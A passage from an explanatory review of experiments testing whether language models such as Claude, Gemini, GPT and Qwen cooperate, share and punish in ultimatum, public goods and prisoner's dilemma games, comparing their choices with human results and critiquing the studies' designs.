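Including the two older results, about a dozen models now have usable offer gaps, which come from three sets of instructions and range from about −30 to +16 points. GPT-4's gap was zero with MobLab's instructions and −26 points with the Indian instructions. Two GPT-3.5 models also had gaps of opposite sign, −23 points for the one that gave advice in Schmidt and colleagues' study and +10 for the one that played in Polachek and colleagues' study. An offer gap therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and can't be treated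 as a fixed trait of the model.

### Giving the recipient part of a veto

Suleiman, and separately Güth and Kovács, varied how much of the proposed split the players kept after a refusal. No published study appears to have repeated these experiments with a language model as the proposer.

The closest test is another of Ali's experiments, in which GPT-4.1 played the three representatives under two voting rules. With majority rule, two groups could outvote the third, and 15 of 24 offers passed, all of them at one group's expense. When every group had a veto, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the weaker groups mainly by blocking bad deals rather than by prompting proposers to make better offers.

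Voting rules, however, only turn the veto on or off. Varying the fraction of the money that survives a refusal would separate explanations that the two standard games can't. A model that overlooks refusals should offer the same amount at every level, while a strategic one should offer less as more of the money survives. If offers rose only when the recipient had no power at all, that would suggest a special kindness toward the powerless. Only one number in the instructions would change, so differences in how the game is described couldn't explain the result.

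Chan and colleagues' version of the ultimatum game, in which a refusal costs the proposer nothing, would make a useful control. If GPT-4 or Kimi K1.5 offered much less in that version than in the dictator game, the mere mention of a refusal would be changing their offers.

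## Do language models contribute less when punishment is removed?

If models contribute to a public good only because others could fine them, removing punishment should lower their contributions. Experiments so far have found changes in both directions. Small open models often contributed more without punishment, but in at least one of those experiments, players weren't warned about the fines before they contributed. A larger model, trained to work in teams, contributed almost all its tokens when others could punish it. When they couldn't, it contributed about four fifths of its tokens at one point in its training and less than a third at another.

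### Qwen models in the Herrmann game

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) recreated the game that Herrmann and colleagues had run in 16 cities. The players were six versions of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Groups of four played for ten rounds, with and without punishment, under the original payoffs and price of fines.

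All six versions contributed 0.25 to 2.32 fewer tokens in the last round when punishment was possible than when it was not. According to Teo, punishment raises people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens.

Teo also tried four names for the same sanction. The main comparison used "deduction". The table shows mean last-round contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| Parameters | No sanction | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
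|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | – | – | – |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | – | – | – |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.0 |

The word "punishment" didn't consistently lower contributions more than milder labels did. Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, rather than its name, lowered contributions. But the name made a large difference in some cases. The 14-billion-parameter version contributed 5.9 tokens when the sanction was called "points" and 10.7 when it was called "punishment", a difference twice as large as the biggest drop in the main comparison. The 7-billion-parameter version contributed slightly more when the sanction was called "fees" than when there was no sanction.

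The 1.5-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions also fined high contributors more than low contributors, as people did in some of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. The 32-billion version mostly fined low contributors, and the other two showed little pattern in whom they fined. Teo cautions that these results changed substantially with the wording of the sanction.

Human free riders sometimes fine contributors in revenge for earlier fines. Teo found almost no link between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. But the punishment prompt listed only the current round's contributions, not the fines a player had received, so players had little information on which to base revenge.

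### A threat that players didn't know about

A fine can deter free riding only if players know about it when they decide how much to contribute. None of the contribution prompts in Teo's appendix mentions a punishment stage. Players read that everyone will see what the others contributed, and in later rounds they also see past contributions and earnings. Fining is mentioned only in a separate prompt, after everyone has contributed.

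The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the threat of punishment raises contributions. In the first round, a player deciding what to contribute would have read the same text in both conditions. In later rounds, fines could have affected contributions only through the earnings in the player's history, and only if the simulation subtracted fines from those earnings. A player that had contributed a lot and earned little might then have contributed less.

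This could explain the drop in the versions that fined high contributors. It doesn't explain why the 3-billion version had the largest drop, since its fines hardly depended on contributions. Some of the differences may be due to chance, and Teo gives no margins of error for them.

The experiment is also limited to a single model family, and the paper reporting it is a working draft. When the software couldn't read a player's answer in the punishment stage, it recorded a punishment of zero, so the data may understate how much players tried to punish.

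The results without punishment don't depend on this missing warning. Participants in St. Gallen, one of the 16 cities, reduced their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round when they couldn't punish each other. The Qwen models' average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every model size. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the 32-billion-parameter version contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature setting.

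Among people, punishment helps partly by preventing this decline in contributions. The Qwen models' contributions did not decline, which would make any benefit smaller. But the 32-billion-parameter version was contributing only 8 of its 20 tokens, so an effective threat could still have raised its contributions by a lot.

### Punishment in other small models

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested a wider range of open models under almost the same rules, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Of the nine models for which a statistical comparison was possible, four contributed less in the last round when players could punish each other, by as much as 53 percent of a player's tokens.

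Most models used punishment. For the median model, at least one player bought punishment in 97 percent of the games. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest drops in contributions. The paper interprets this to mean that these models respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. But falling contributions could also have led to more punishment by giving players more reasons to punish.

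Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone, and each model's contributions were the same with and without the option to punish. Without it, every Qwen3-8B player ended up contributing everything and every Qwen3-14B player contributed half. If they did the same when punishment was possible, no player stood out as a free rider.

Punishment also could not have raised last-round contributions much in four of the eleven models with complete results, because without it they were already contributing at least 97 percent of their tokens by then. Contributions this high when nobody could punish are consistent with intrinsic fairness, but a model that always picked the largest number would produce them too.

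This study and Teo's both tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of how reliable the numbers are. Without punishment, Qwen2.5-7B contributed 48 percent in the last round here and 78 percent in Teo's experiment. Qwen2.5-14B contributed 79 percent here and 62 percent in Teo's. These gaps of 30 and 17 points are larger than any punishment effect in Teo's main comparison. The two studies used the same rules but different instructions and technical settings.

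### A model that needed the threat

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that punishment can raise a model's contributions. The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organizations of up to nine copies of itself, which shared a reward for what they achieved together. They then tested versions saved at different points in training, including on a public goods game that wasn't part of the training.

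When players could punish each other, average contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. Without punishment, they varied enormously.

| Training step | Contribution without punishment | Approximate punishment effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | +45 to +48 points |
| 100 | 81% | +13 to +16 points |
| 150 | 31% | +63 to +66 points |
| 200 | 51% | +43 to +46 points |

Between steps 100 and 150 of training, the model lost most of its tendency to contribute without punishment. Tests that always included punishment would have missed this change, because the model's contributions in those conditions appeared unchanged. At step 150, punishment had a larger effect on the model's contributions than the effects Fehr and Gächter found in people.

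Strategic fairness predicts this pattern, but fear of fines may not fully explain it. Every saved version of the model began the game generously even without punishment. In versions saved from step 150 onward, contributions then collapsed over the rounds, and in 71 percent of games nobody contributed anything in the last round. A selfish player facing no fines would have kept its tokens from the start. The later decline looks more like players withdrawing as others contributed less.

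Punishment may also have reassured players that the rest of the group would contribute, as it seems to have done for Shinada and Yamagishi's students. Another of Zarov and colleagues' games suggests that trust mattered. Eight players chose between a guaranteed payoff and a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share who cooperated fell from 98 to 56 percent over training. The players' written reasoning referred more often to the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but not more often to self-interest.

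Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made the model's cooperation more conditional but did not make the model simply selfish. This fits the results, although the reasoning comes from a different game.

The change over training also makes it hard to describe the punishment effect as a fixed property of a model. The versions at steps 100 and 150 had the same design and original training text, but 50 more steps of training on unrelated tasks quadrupled the effect.

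### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

People can learn to prefer groups that punish free riders. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants repeatedly chose between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and a group without sanctions. Even those who initially preferred the group without sanctions increasingly moved to the other, and about 93 percent of participants had joined it by the final rounds.

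*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted this experiment for language models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Each player then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

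Unlike Teo's, these prompts described the sanctions before players contributed. Each player would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone joined the same group and contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Player | Mean contribution | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
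| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |

Free riders here are players who contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The models' figures are averages over all 15 rounds of five games, except for o3-mini at high reasoning, which played only one game because of the cost.

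Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did and almost always joined the group with sanctions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, usually avoided sanctions and contributed little. These results don't establish that sanctions caused the difference, because players chose their own groups. A player that already intended to contribute had good reason to join a group that could punish free riders or reward contributors, while one that intended to free ride had good reason to avoid it. Contributions could therefore have differed greatly between the two groups even if the threat of punishment had no effect on anyone.

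A player's choice of group also changed its return on contributing. For each token it contributed, a player got back 1.6 tokens divided by the number of members in its group. That was 0.23 tokens in a group of seven and 0.8 in a group of two. A player alone in a group got back the full 1.6, so even a selfish player should have contributed everything. One copy of o1-preview, another reasoning model, gave this argument in round 14 for contributing all 20 tokens.

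A better test would assign players to a group, as Fehr and Gächter did with people. The closest Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues came was varying the strength of the punishment. When a punishment token took away only 1 token instead of 3, Llama-3.3-70B's contributions stayed at about 94 percent. This is modest evidence that avoiding fines was not its main motive, since a smaller fine should be a weaker deterrent. But this was a single game, and Llama players hardly ever punished each other, so the size of the fine may have mattered little. They could also still have contributed to earn rewards.

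### o1-mini's case for free riding

The players also had to explain their choices, and one copy of o1-mini gave a standard argument for contributing only under threat. In the first round, it joined the group with sanctions and contributed 10 tokens. It said that sanctions would encourage others to contribute. The other members punished it, and it ended the round with a loss of about 11 tokens.

In the second round, the model switched to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. It explained that the group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation". Others had been contributing about 10 tokens, and it could benefit without contributing. By the sixth round, it cited the absence of penalties as one of the group's advantages.

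This is a clear statement of strategic reasoning, and the player's choices matched it. However, the player avoided the threat by leaving the group instead of contributing more. Strategic fairness would require o1-mini to contribute generously if it couldn't leave, and this example can't show whether it would have.

Even the cooperative models' explanations were sometimes strategic. When a Llama player contributed everything in round 6, its explanation was that this would raise the group's earnings and its own, and might influence the others' rewards and punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the explanations for contributions, and it identified an appeal to cooperation in 91.5 percent of those from the cooperative models but a wish to avoid retaliation in only 13.5 percent.

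### How models use rewards and punishments

People in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues punished more often than they rewarded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that every model they tested rewarded more often than it punished, and they question whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer positive interactions.

The ratio of punishments to rewards also depends on how other players behave. Llama and GPT-4o groups had no free riders by the study's definition, so their members had little to punish. In one o3-mini group, every member contributed 10 tokens in every round, and the player whose explanations the researchers published assigned no rewards or punishments because nobody had deviated from the norm.

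Rewards are a weak incentive to contribute if everyone gets them. A reward moves 1 token from the giver to the recipient, so players who all reward each other equally end up with as many tokens as before. A Llama player suggested doing this to maintain the cooperative atmosphere. To encourage contributions, players would have to reward high contributors more than low ones.

Models also seem unlikely to invent peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed and proposed their own rules in three simulated environments, including a public goods game. In 30 trials, they often proposed penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation to impose. They never proposed a rule under which agents would pay to punish each other, although an automated search for good rules did produce one.

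The small models in the benchmark study did buy punishment in most of their games, but they couldn't give rewards. The preference for rewards may therefore appear only when models can choose between rewards and punishment, or only in larger models. Nobody seems to have tested the same models both with and without the option to reward.

### When the prompt tells players to be selfish

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, studied whether a brief exchange of messages helps models cooperate. In one experiment, Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. They contributed 48 percent of their tokens without communication and 71 percent when each could first send a single word to the others.

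The prompt told every player that its "sole objective is to maximize your personal score", so the game tests skill at maximizing that score. A model may contribute because it predicts, correctly or not, that contributing will raise its score, and it may keep its tokens simply because it is following the instruction. An intrinsically fair model could show its fairness only by ignoring the instruction.

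The models played poorly. If every player had contributed nothing and punished no one, each would have earned 200 tokens over ten rounds. The models earned an average of 184 without communication. With communication, they contributed more but earned only 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signaled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

The models didn't always understand the threat of punishment, either. In the final round of one game, a Qwen player decided to contribute nothing because there would be no more chances to punish. But the rules let players punish each other after seeing the contributions in every round, including the last. The player didn't write that nobody would pay for a fine with no future benefit, though it may have reasoned that way.

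Madmoun and Lahlou also tried multiplying the pot by 4. In that version, contributions were 55 percent without communication and 100 percent with it. But with four players, each token contributed returned exactly 1 token to its contributor. Players lost nothing by contributing, so the high contributions are weak evidence of fairness. Every version of the ten-round game included punishment, so the study can't provide an estimate of its effect.

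### Taking punishment away from frontier models

Frontier models from the leading companies remain largely untested on this question. No published experiment appears to have had them play a public goods game with peer punishment and removed the punishment partway through.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) has the closest design. Groups of identical agents first played without a manager or any communication, and later stages added enforcement and then reduced oversight. In the first stage, Claude and GPT-4o contributed about 10 of their 20 tokens on average, Gemini 12, DeepSeek 8.4, Grok 1.5, and Qwen none.

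Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini therefore contributed at least half their tokens without a manager enforcing contributions. Qwen contributed nothing, so enforcement could raise its contribution the most. But a manager differs from peers who can impose fines. Developers train models to follow requests, so a model might obey a manager's instruction to contribute even with no penalty for disobeying.

Removing peer punishment midway would help separate the explanations. Suppose a group has been contributing nearly everything and the experimenter announces that fines are no longer possible. If contributions fall in the very next round, before anyone has seen the others cut back, the players are responding to the loss of the threat or expect that others will. If contributions fall only gradually, the players are probably reacting to each other. If contributions don't fall at all, the players may be intrinsically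 fair or may be repeating what they did before. A second group that never had punishment would help tell these two apart, because its players would have no habit of contributing under threat.

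## Do language models stop cooperating when no later round remains?

Some language models stop cooperating in the last round. In ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its matches until round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, although it closely followed its opponents' choices. Experiments that change what the prompt says about the future have found smaller and less consistent effects, mostly in older or much smaller models.

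Refusals and fines let players retaliate at once. In a repeated game, players can also retaliate by not cooperating in later rounds. That threat works only while later rounds remain, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a round they know is the last.

### How a known end removes the threat

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing.

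The reasoning that stops selfish players from contributing to a public good over a known number of rounds is called backward induction. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, it works like this:

1. In round 10, there is no future cooperation to protect. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a player who cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 against a player who defects. Both players therefore defect.
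2. In round 9, both know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating can't bring a later reward, so they defect again.
3. The same applies to every earlier round, so the players never cooperate.

People, by contrast, often cooperate early on, and *SODE* (2026), a study of groups of model agents, notes that their cooperation often collapses near the end. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, between 10 and 20 percent of people typically still cooperate in the last round.

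Even a selfish player can gain by cooperating until near the end if the partner might reciprocate. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, cooperating in all ten earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32. A strategically fair player would therefore cooperate until round 10 and then defect, while an intrinsically fair player would keep cooperating and give up the extra 2 points.

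Backward induction starts from the last round, so players can't use it if they don't know which round that will be. With these payoffs, two selfish players can keep cooperating if there is always at least a 50 percent chance of another round and each expects the other to respond to any defection by defecting forever.

### Which models defected in round 10?

The largest test is Affonso's April 2026 study, in which 25 models played 38 games, producing 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompts gave the total number of rounds and labeled the options with neutral letters, so the word "cooperate" couldn't influence the choice.

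Nine frontier models played only against scripted opponents, which followed fixed rules such as tit-for-tat. The other 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, also played each other and copies of themselves. The table shows how often selected models cooperated, in percent. The last two columns cover all rounds after the first.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
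|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 71 | 56 | 57 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69 | 65 | 56 | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 69 | 59 | 59 | 91.7 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 67 | 61 | 32 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 67 | 54 | 0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 66 | 47 | 2 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

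Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of all 61 matches. In the first nine rounds it behaved much like the Claude models, which gave little warning of the change. Overall, it returned cooperation 77.5 percent of the time, but that figure includes the last round, when it never did. Without that round, the rate would be about 87 percent, assuming its opponents cooperated equally often throughout.

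GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, which is what backward induction recommends for two selfish players. This was a poor strategy against many of the scripted opponents. Against tit-for-tat, for example, constant defection earns less than half as many points as cooperating until round 9.

The endgame effect also differed among the Claude models. Across its 72 matches, Opus 4.6 cooperated 40 times in round 9 and 41 times in round 10. Sonnet 4.5 had a similar overall cooperation rate, but it fell by 29 percentage points in the last round.

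### Do the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake?

Affonso suggests that the Claude models that kept cooperating treat cooperation as a "terminal value," something they pursue for its own sake. As evidence, Affonso notes that they cooperated in the last round 56 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for humans. But Affonso also acknowledges that the models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation.

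These models cooperated conditionally. After an opponent defected, Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time. Its overall cooperation rate fell by 29 points between rounds 1 and 2, as soon as it had seen an opponent's move. Three of the 13 scripted opponents in the prisoner's dilemma open by defecting and a fourth does so half the time, so about 27 percent of those matches begin with an opponent's defection. Retaliation can therefore account for nearly all of the early drop.

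The last-round rate also depended heavily on the choice of opponents. If Opus 4.6 kept responding to its opponents as it did on average, it would cooperate in 57 percent of last rounds when 59 percent of opponents had cooperated in round 9. A player that only copied the opponent's previous move would cooperate in the last round against about two thirds of the 13 scripts. Opus's rate would have been lower with more scripts that always defect and higher with more that always cooperate.

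This makes the comparison with people misleading. Human players usually face other people, who also know that the end is coming and may already have defected, while the scripts' moves don't depend on when the game ends. The model averages also include games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In one, players decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't crowded, so even in the last round a selfish player's best choice depends on what the others do.

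The estimate of Opus 4.6's last-round rate is also imprecise. It comes from one match per game and opponent, 72 in all, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 45 to 68 percent.

Even so, Opus 4.6's steady cooperation rate in rounds 9 and 10 is evidence against purely strategic cooperation. If it had stopped cooperating with friendly opponents in round 10, its overall rate should have fallen sharply, as Gemini's did. It probably kept cooperating with most of them, even though defecting would have earned it more and they could no longer respond.

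Retaliating against defectors doesn't rule out intrinsic fairness either. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a player whose dislike of being ahead (β) is above 0.4 prefers 3 points each to earning 5 while the partner gets nothing. But every player in the theory prefers 1 point each to earning nothing while the partner gets 5. A fair player can therefore cooperate in the last round with a partner they trust and defect against one they don't, as Opus 4.6 seems to have done.

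A selfish player acting out of habit could do the same. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyzes players who follow a rule with the same probability in every round, so they can't save a defection for the end. Their rule is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. Such players can sustain full cooperation when

(*H* − 1)(*R* − *P*) ≥ 2(*T* − *R*)

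where *H* is the number of rounds, *R* is what each player earns when both cooperate, *P* is what each earns when both defect, and *T* is what a lone defector earns. With payoffs of 3, 1 and 5, three rounds are enough. A language model could have picked up a similar habit from the many texts that praise tit-for-tat.

A last-round cooperation rate pooled over scripted opponents can't separate fairness from a habit of reciprocating. Affonso's public data would allow a sharper check by showing how often each model cooperated in round 10 with opponents who had cooperated in all nine earlier rounds. A high rate would be clearer evidence that the model cooperates without the threat of retaliation, but the model could still be reciprocating out of habit. Single-round games help rule that out because there are no earlier moves to copy.

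### Changing what the prompt says about the future

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated an experiment that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run with people. Six language models played prisoner's dilemmas that either lasted exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds or continued after each round with a probability of 0, 50 or 75 percent, which gives the same average lengths. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

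| Average length | People, fixed end | People, random end | Six models, fixed end | Six models, random end | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed end | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 9 | 16 | 33 | 38 | 100 |
| 2 rounds | 10 | 27 | 21 | 38 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 rounds | 21 | 38 | 24 | 38 | 31 | 99 |

A game with no chance of continuing is the same as a one-round game, and people treated the two alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100 percent of the time in the game with no chance of continuing, but only 38 percent of the time in the one-round game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates were 63 and 25 percent. Mentioning a rule for continuing seems to have affected both models' choices more than the actual chance of another round. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated less than 10 percent of the time in every condition.

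If the two Claude models had been fair whether or not later rounds followed, they should have cooperated more in the plain one-round game. But they are older than the models Affonso tested, and the prompt told them to act as university students, so the result may not apply to Opus 4.6.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of different opponents by showing models the same scripted records of past play. It told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99 percent chance of another. It tested seven families of small open models, each at three stages of training.

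| Game | Cooperation in a final round | Cooperation with a 99% chance of another |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 73.7% | 73.2% |
| Paying to help two others | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Limiting use of a shared resource | 43.9% | 59.0% |

On average, the models contributed to the public good just as often when no later round remained. In the shared resource game, they did respond to whether later rounds remained, so they weren't simply ignoring that part of the prompt. The difference between the two conditions in that game was 6 points for models with only pretraining, 14 after training on example answers, and 25 after further training on preferences or rewards.

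A second test by Liu and colleagues makes the public goods result less certain. They changed the payoffs and had the models make new decisions with and without records from real games. Without records, models at the last stage of training contributed about 63 percent of the time when the game might continue and 47 percent when it was ending. With records, the rates were 41 and 35 percent.

The records lowered contributions even in the final round, by an average of 12 to 16 points depending on the training stage, although the effect varied widely between model families. A player who contributes in that round gives up the same number of points whatever others did before, so the models seem to have been reacting to past behavior even when they had nothing to gain from it, as Opus 4.6 may have done. The prompt for a continuing game also told the model to maximize its long-run points and said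 that its actions would be visible later, so the conditions differed in more than the chance of another round.

The largest Qwen model in Teo's experiment likewise contributed 2 to 3 more of its 20 tokens when the end was uncertain, even though its contributions barely fell in an announced last round.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used the same payoffs as the standard version above but varied the chance that a match would end after each round. The threat of lasting retaliation is strong enough to keep selfish players cooperating when that chance is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent. At 75 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned to defection, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and did badly as a result. This agrees with Affonso's finding that some Gemini models cooperate only when doing so raises their own payoff, although Payne and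 Alloui-Cros ran each tournament just once.

Steady cooperation is less informative when players don't know which round is the last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time through round 15. The first version of the paper counted this as a departure from backward induction. A later version corrected the mistake, since the prompts never stated when the game would end.

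A longer expected future doesn't always increase cooperation. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied the expected length of a repeated trust game from about 3 to 20 rounds. Cooperation was near its highest at about 13 rounds, and the models' ranking changed with the length.

### Cooperation across model generations

New versions of a model can cooperate much more or much less than the ones they replace. Affonso reports these average cooperation rates over all rounds.

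| Model line | Earlier to later versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50%, GPT-4.1 39%, GPT-5 6% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 29%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |

Among the smaller models, cooperation fell with newer OpenAI releases and rose with newer Google ones. The paper describes these as the trends for each company overall, but GPT-5.4 reversed most of the drop in cooperation seen in GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

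Anthropic's four frontier models stayed between 69 and 72 percent across two generations, while its cheaper Haiku models were at about 39 percent. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative, but the models also faced different opponents. The Haiku models also played other language models, and about half of their choices came just after an opponent had defected, compared with 28 percent for Opus 4.6.

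A newer model can cooperate more on average without being more intrinsically fair. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated about seven times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but like Gemini 3 Pro, it cooperated for most of the game and defected at the end. Much of the increase was therefore strategic. The offer gap of Google's models also widened between generations in Polachek and colleagues' bargaining games.

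## Do models share less when they reason before answering?

Reasoning has made some models much less cooperative. GPT-4o contributed to a public good 96 percent of the time when it answered directly, but only 33 percent of the time when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. In several newer models, the drop is small or absent. There is some evidence that reasoning removes cooperation mainly when the other player cannot retaliate, as we would expect if the models' fairness were strategic.

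### Spontaneous giving in people

The idea that generosity is a first response comes from research on people. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game contributed more than people who took longer. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and that reflection makes them more selfish.

Rand later proposed that people cooperate out of habit, because cooperating usually benefits them in daily life, where others can return favors or retaliate. They recognize that a one-round game with strangers is different only when they reflect. If this is right, reflection should reduce cooperation when there are no later consequences and have no effect when there are. Rand's 2016 review of 67 studies found this pattern.

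Other tests have been less favorable. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment, and people told to hurry contributed almost exactly as much as people told to wait. But about two thirds of those told to hurry missed the deadline. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed about 10 percentage points more, though people who decide quickly may differ from those who don't. Capraro and Cococcioni found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) cites another study in which extra time to reflect didn't change behavior in the dictator game.

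### GPT-4o with more steps

Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested the same idea on models in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. GPT-4o was one of four players in a single-round public goods game without punishment. It had 100 points and could contribute all of them or none. The experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally, so a player who contributed lost 50 points and gave each of the others 50.

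In one experiment, the model had to list a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. With five or six steps, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 percent, and longer lists didn't bring it back up. In another, after the model answered, the experimenters asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and answer again. This cut cooperation by 57.7 percent.

Almost any disturbance would lower the score of a model that starts at 96 percent, but choosing at random would lower it only to 50 percent, and GPT-4o with 15 steps fell well below that. The reflection result is harder to interpret, because asking a model to think again may suggest that its first answer was wrong. Asking models that had kept their points to reconsider would help show whether reflection makes them more selfish or just makes them change their answers.

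The prompt did not include an instruction to earn as much as possible. In one published example, GPT-4o added that goal itself, ending its five steps with a reminder to protect its self-interest.

### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running 100 trials of each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who would receive double.

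| Without → with reasoning | Dictator gift (%) | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contributed to public good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Cooperation rates all fell with reasoning, but by very different amounts. Claude with extended thinking still contributed to the public good in 93 of 100 trials. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, so reasoning can't be the only cause of low cooperation.

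The Claude pair is also the only one that compares the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. The models in the other pairs may differ in training as well as in how long they reason. In the two cleanest comparisons, reasoning in written steps cut GPT-4o's contributions by 63 points, while extended thinking cut Claude's by only 6.

Dictator gifts fell less than cooperation did in the OpenAI and Google pairs. o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of dictator games, but its average and spread imply that it gave half in nearly all the others, so it wasn't purely selfish. Yet it contributed to the public good only 20 percent of the time. Free riders can exploit contributors, a risk dictators don't face, so reasoning may have made o1 more suspicious of the other players as well as more selfish.

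DeepSeek-R1's gifts were much more uniform, at around 28 percent, which is also the human average. But R1 gave nothing under the Indian instructions that Polachek and colleagues used, so how much it gave depended heavily on the prompt.

### Punishing others

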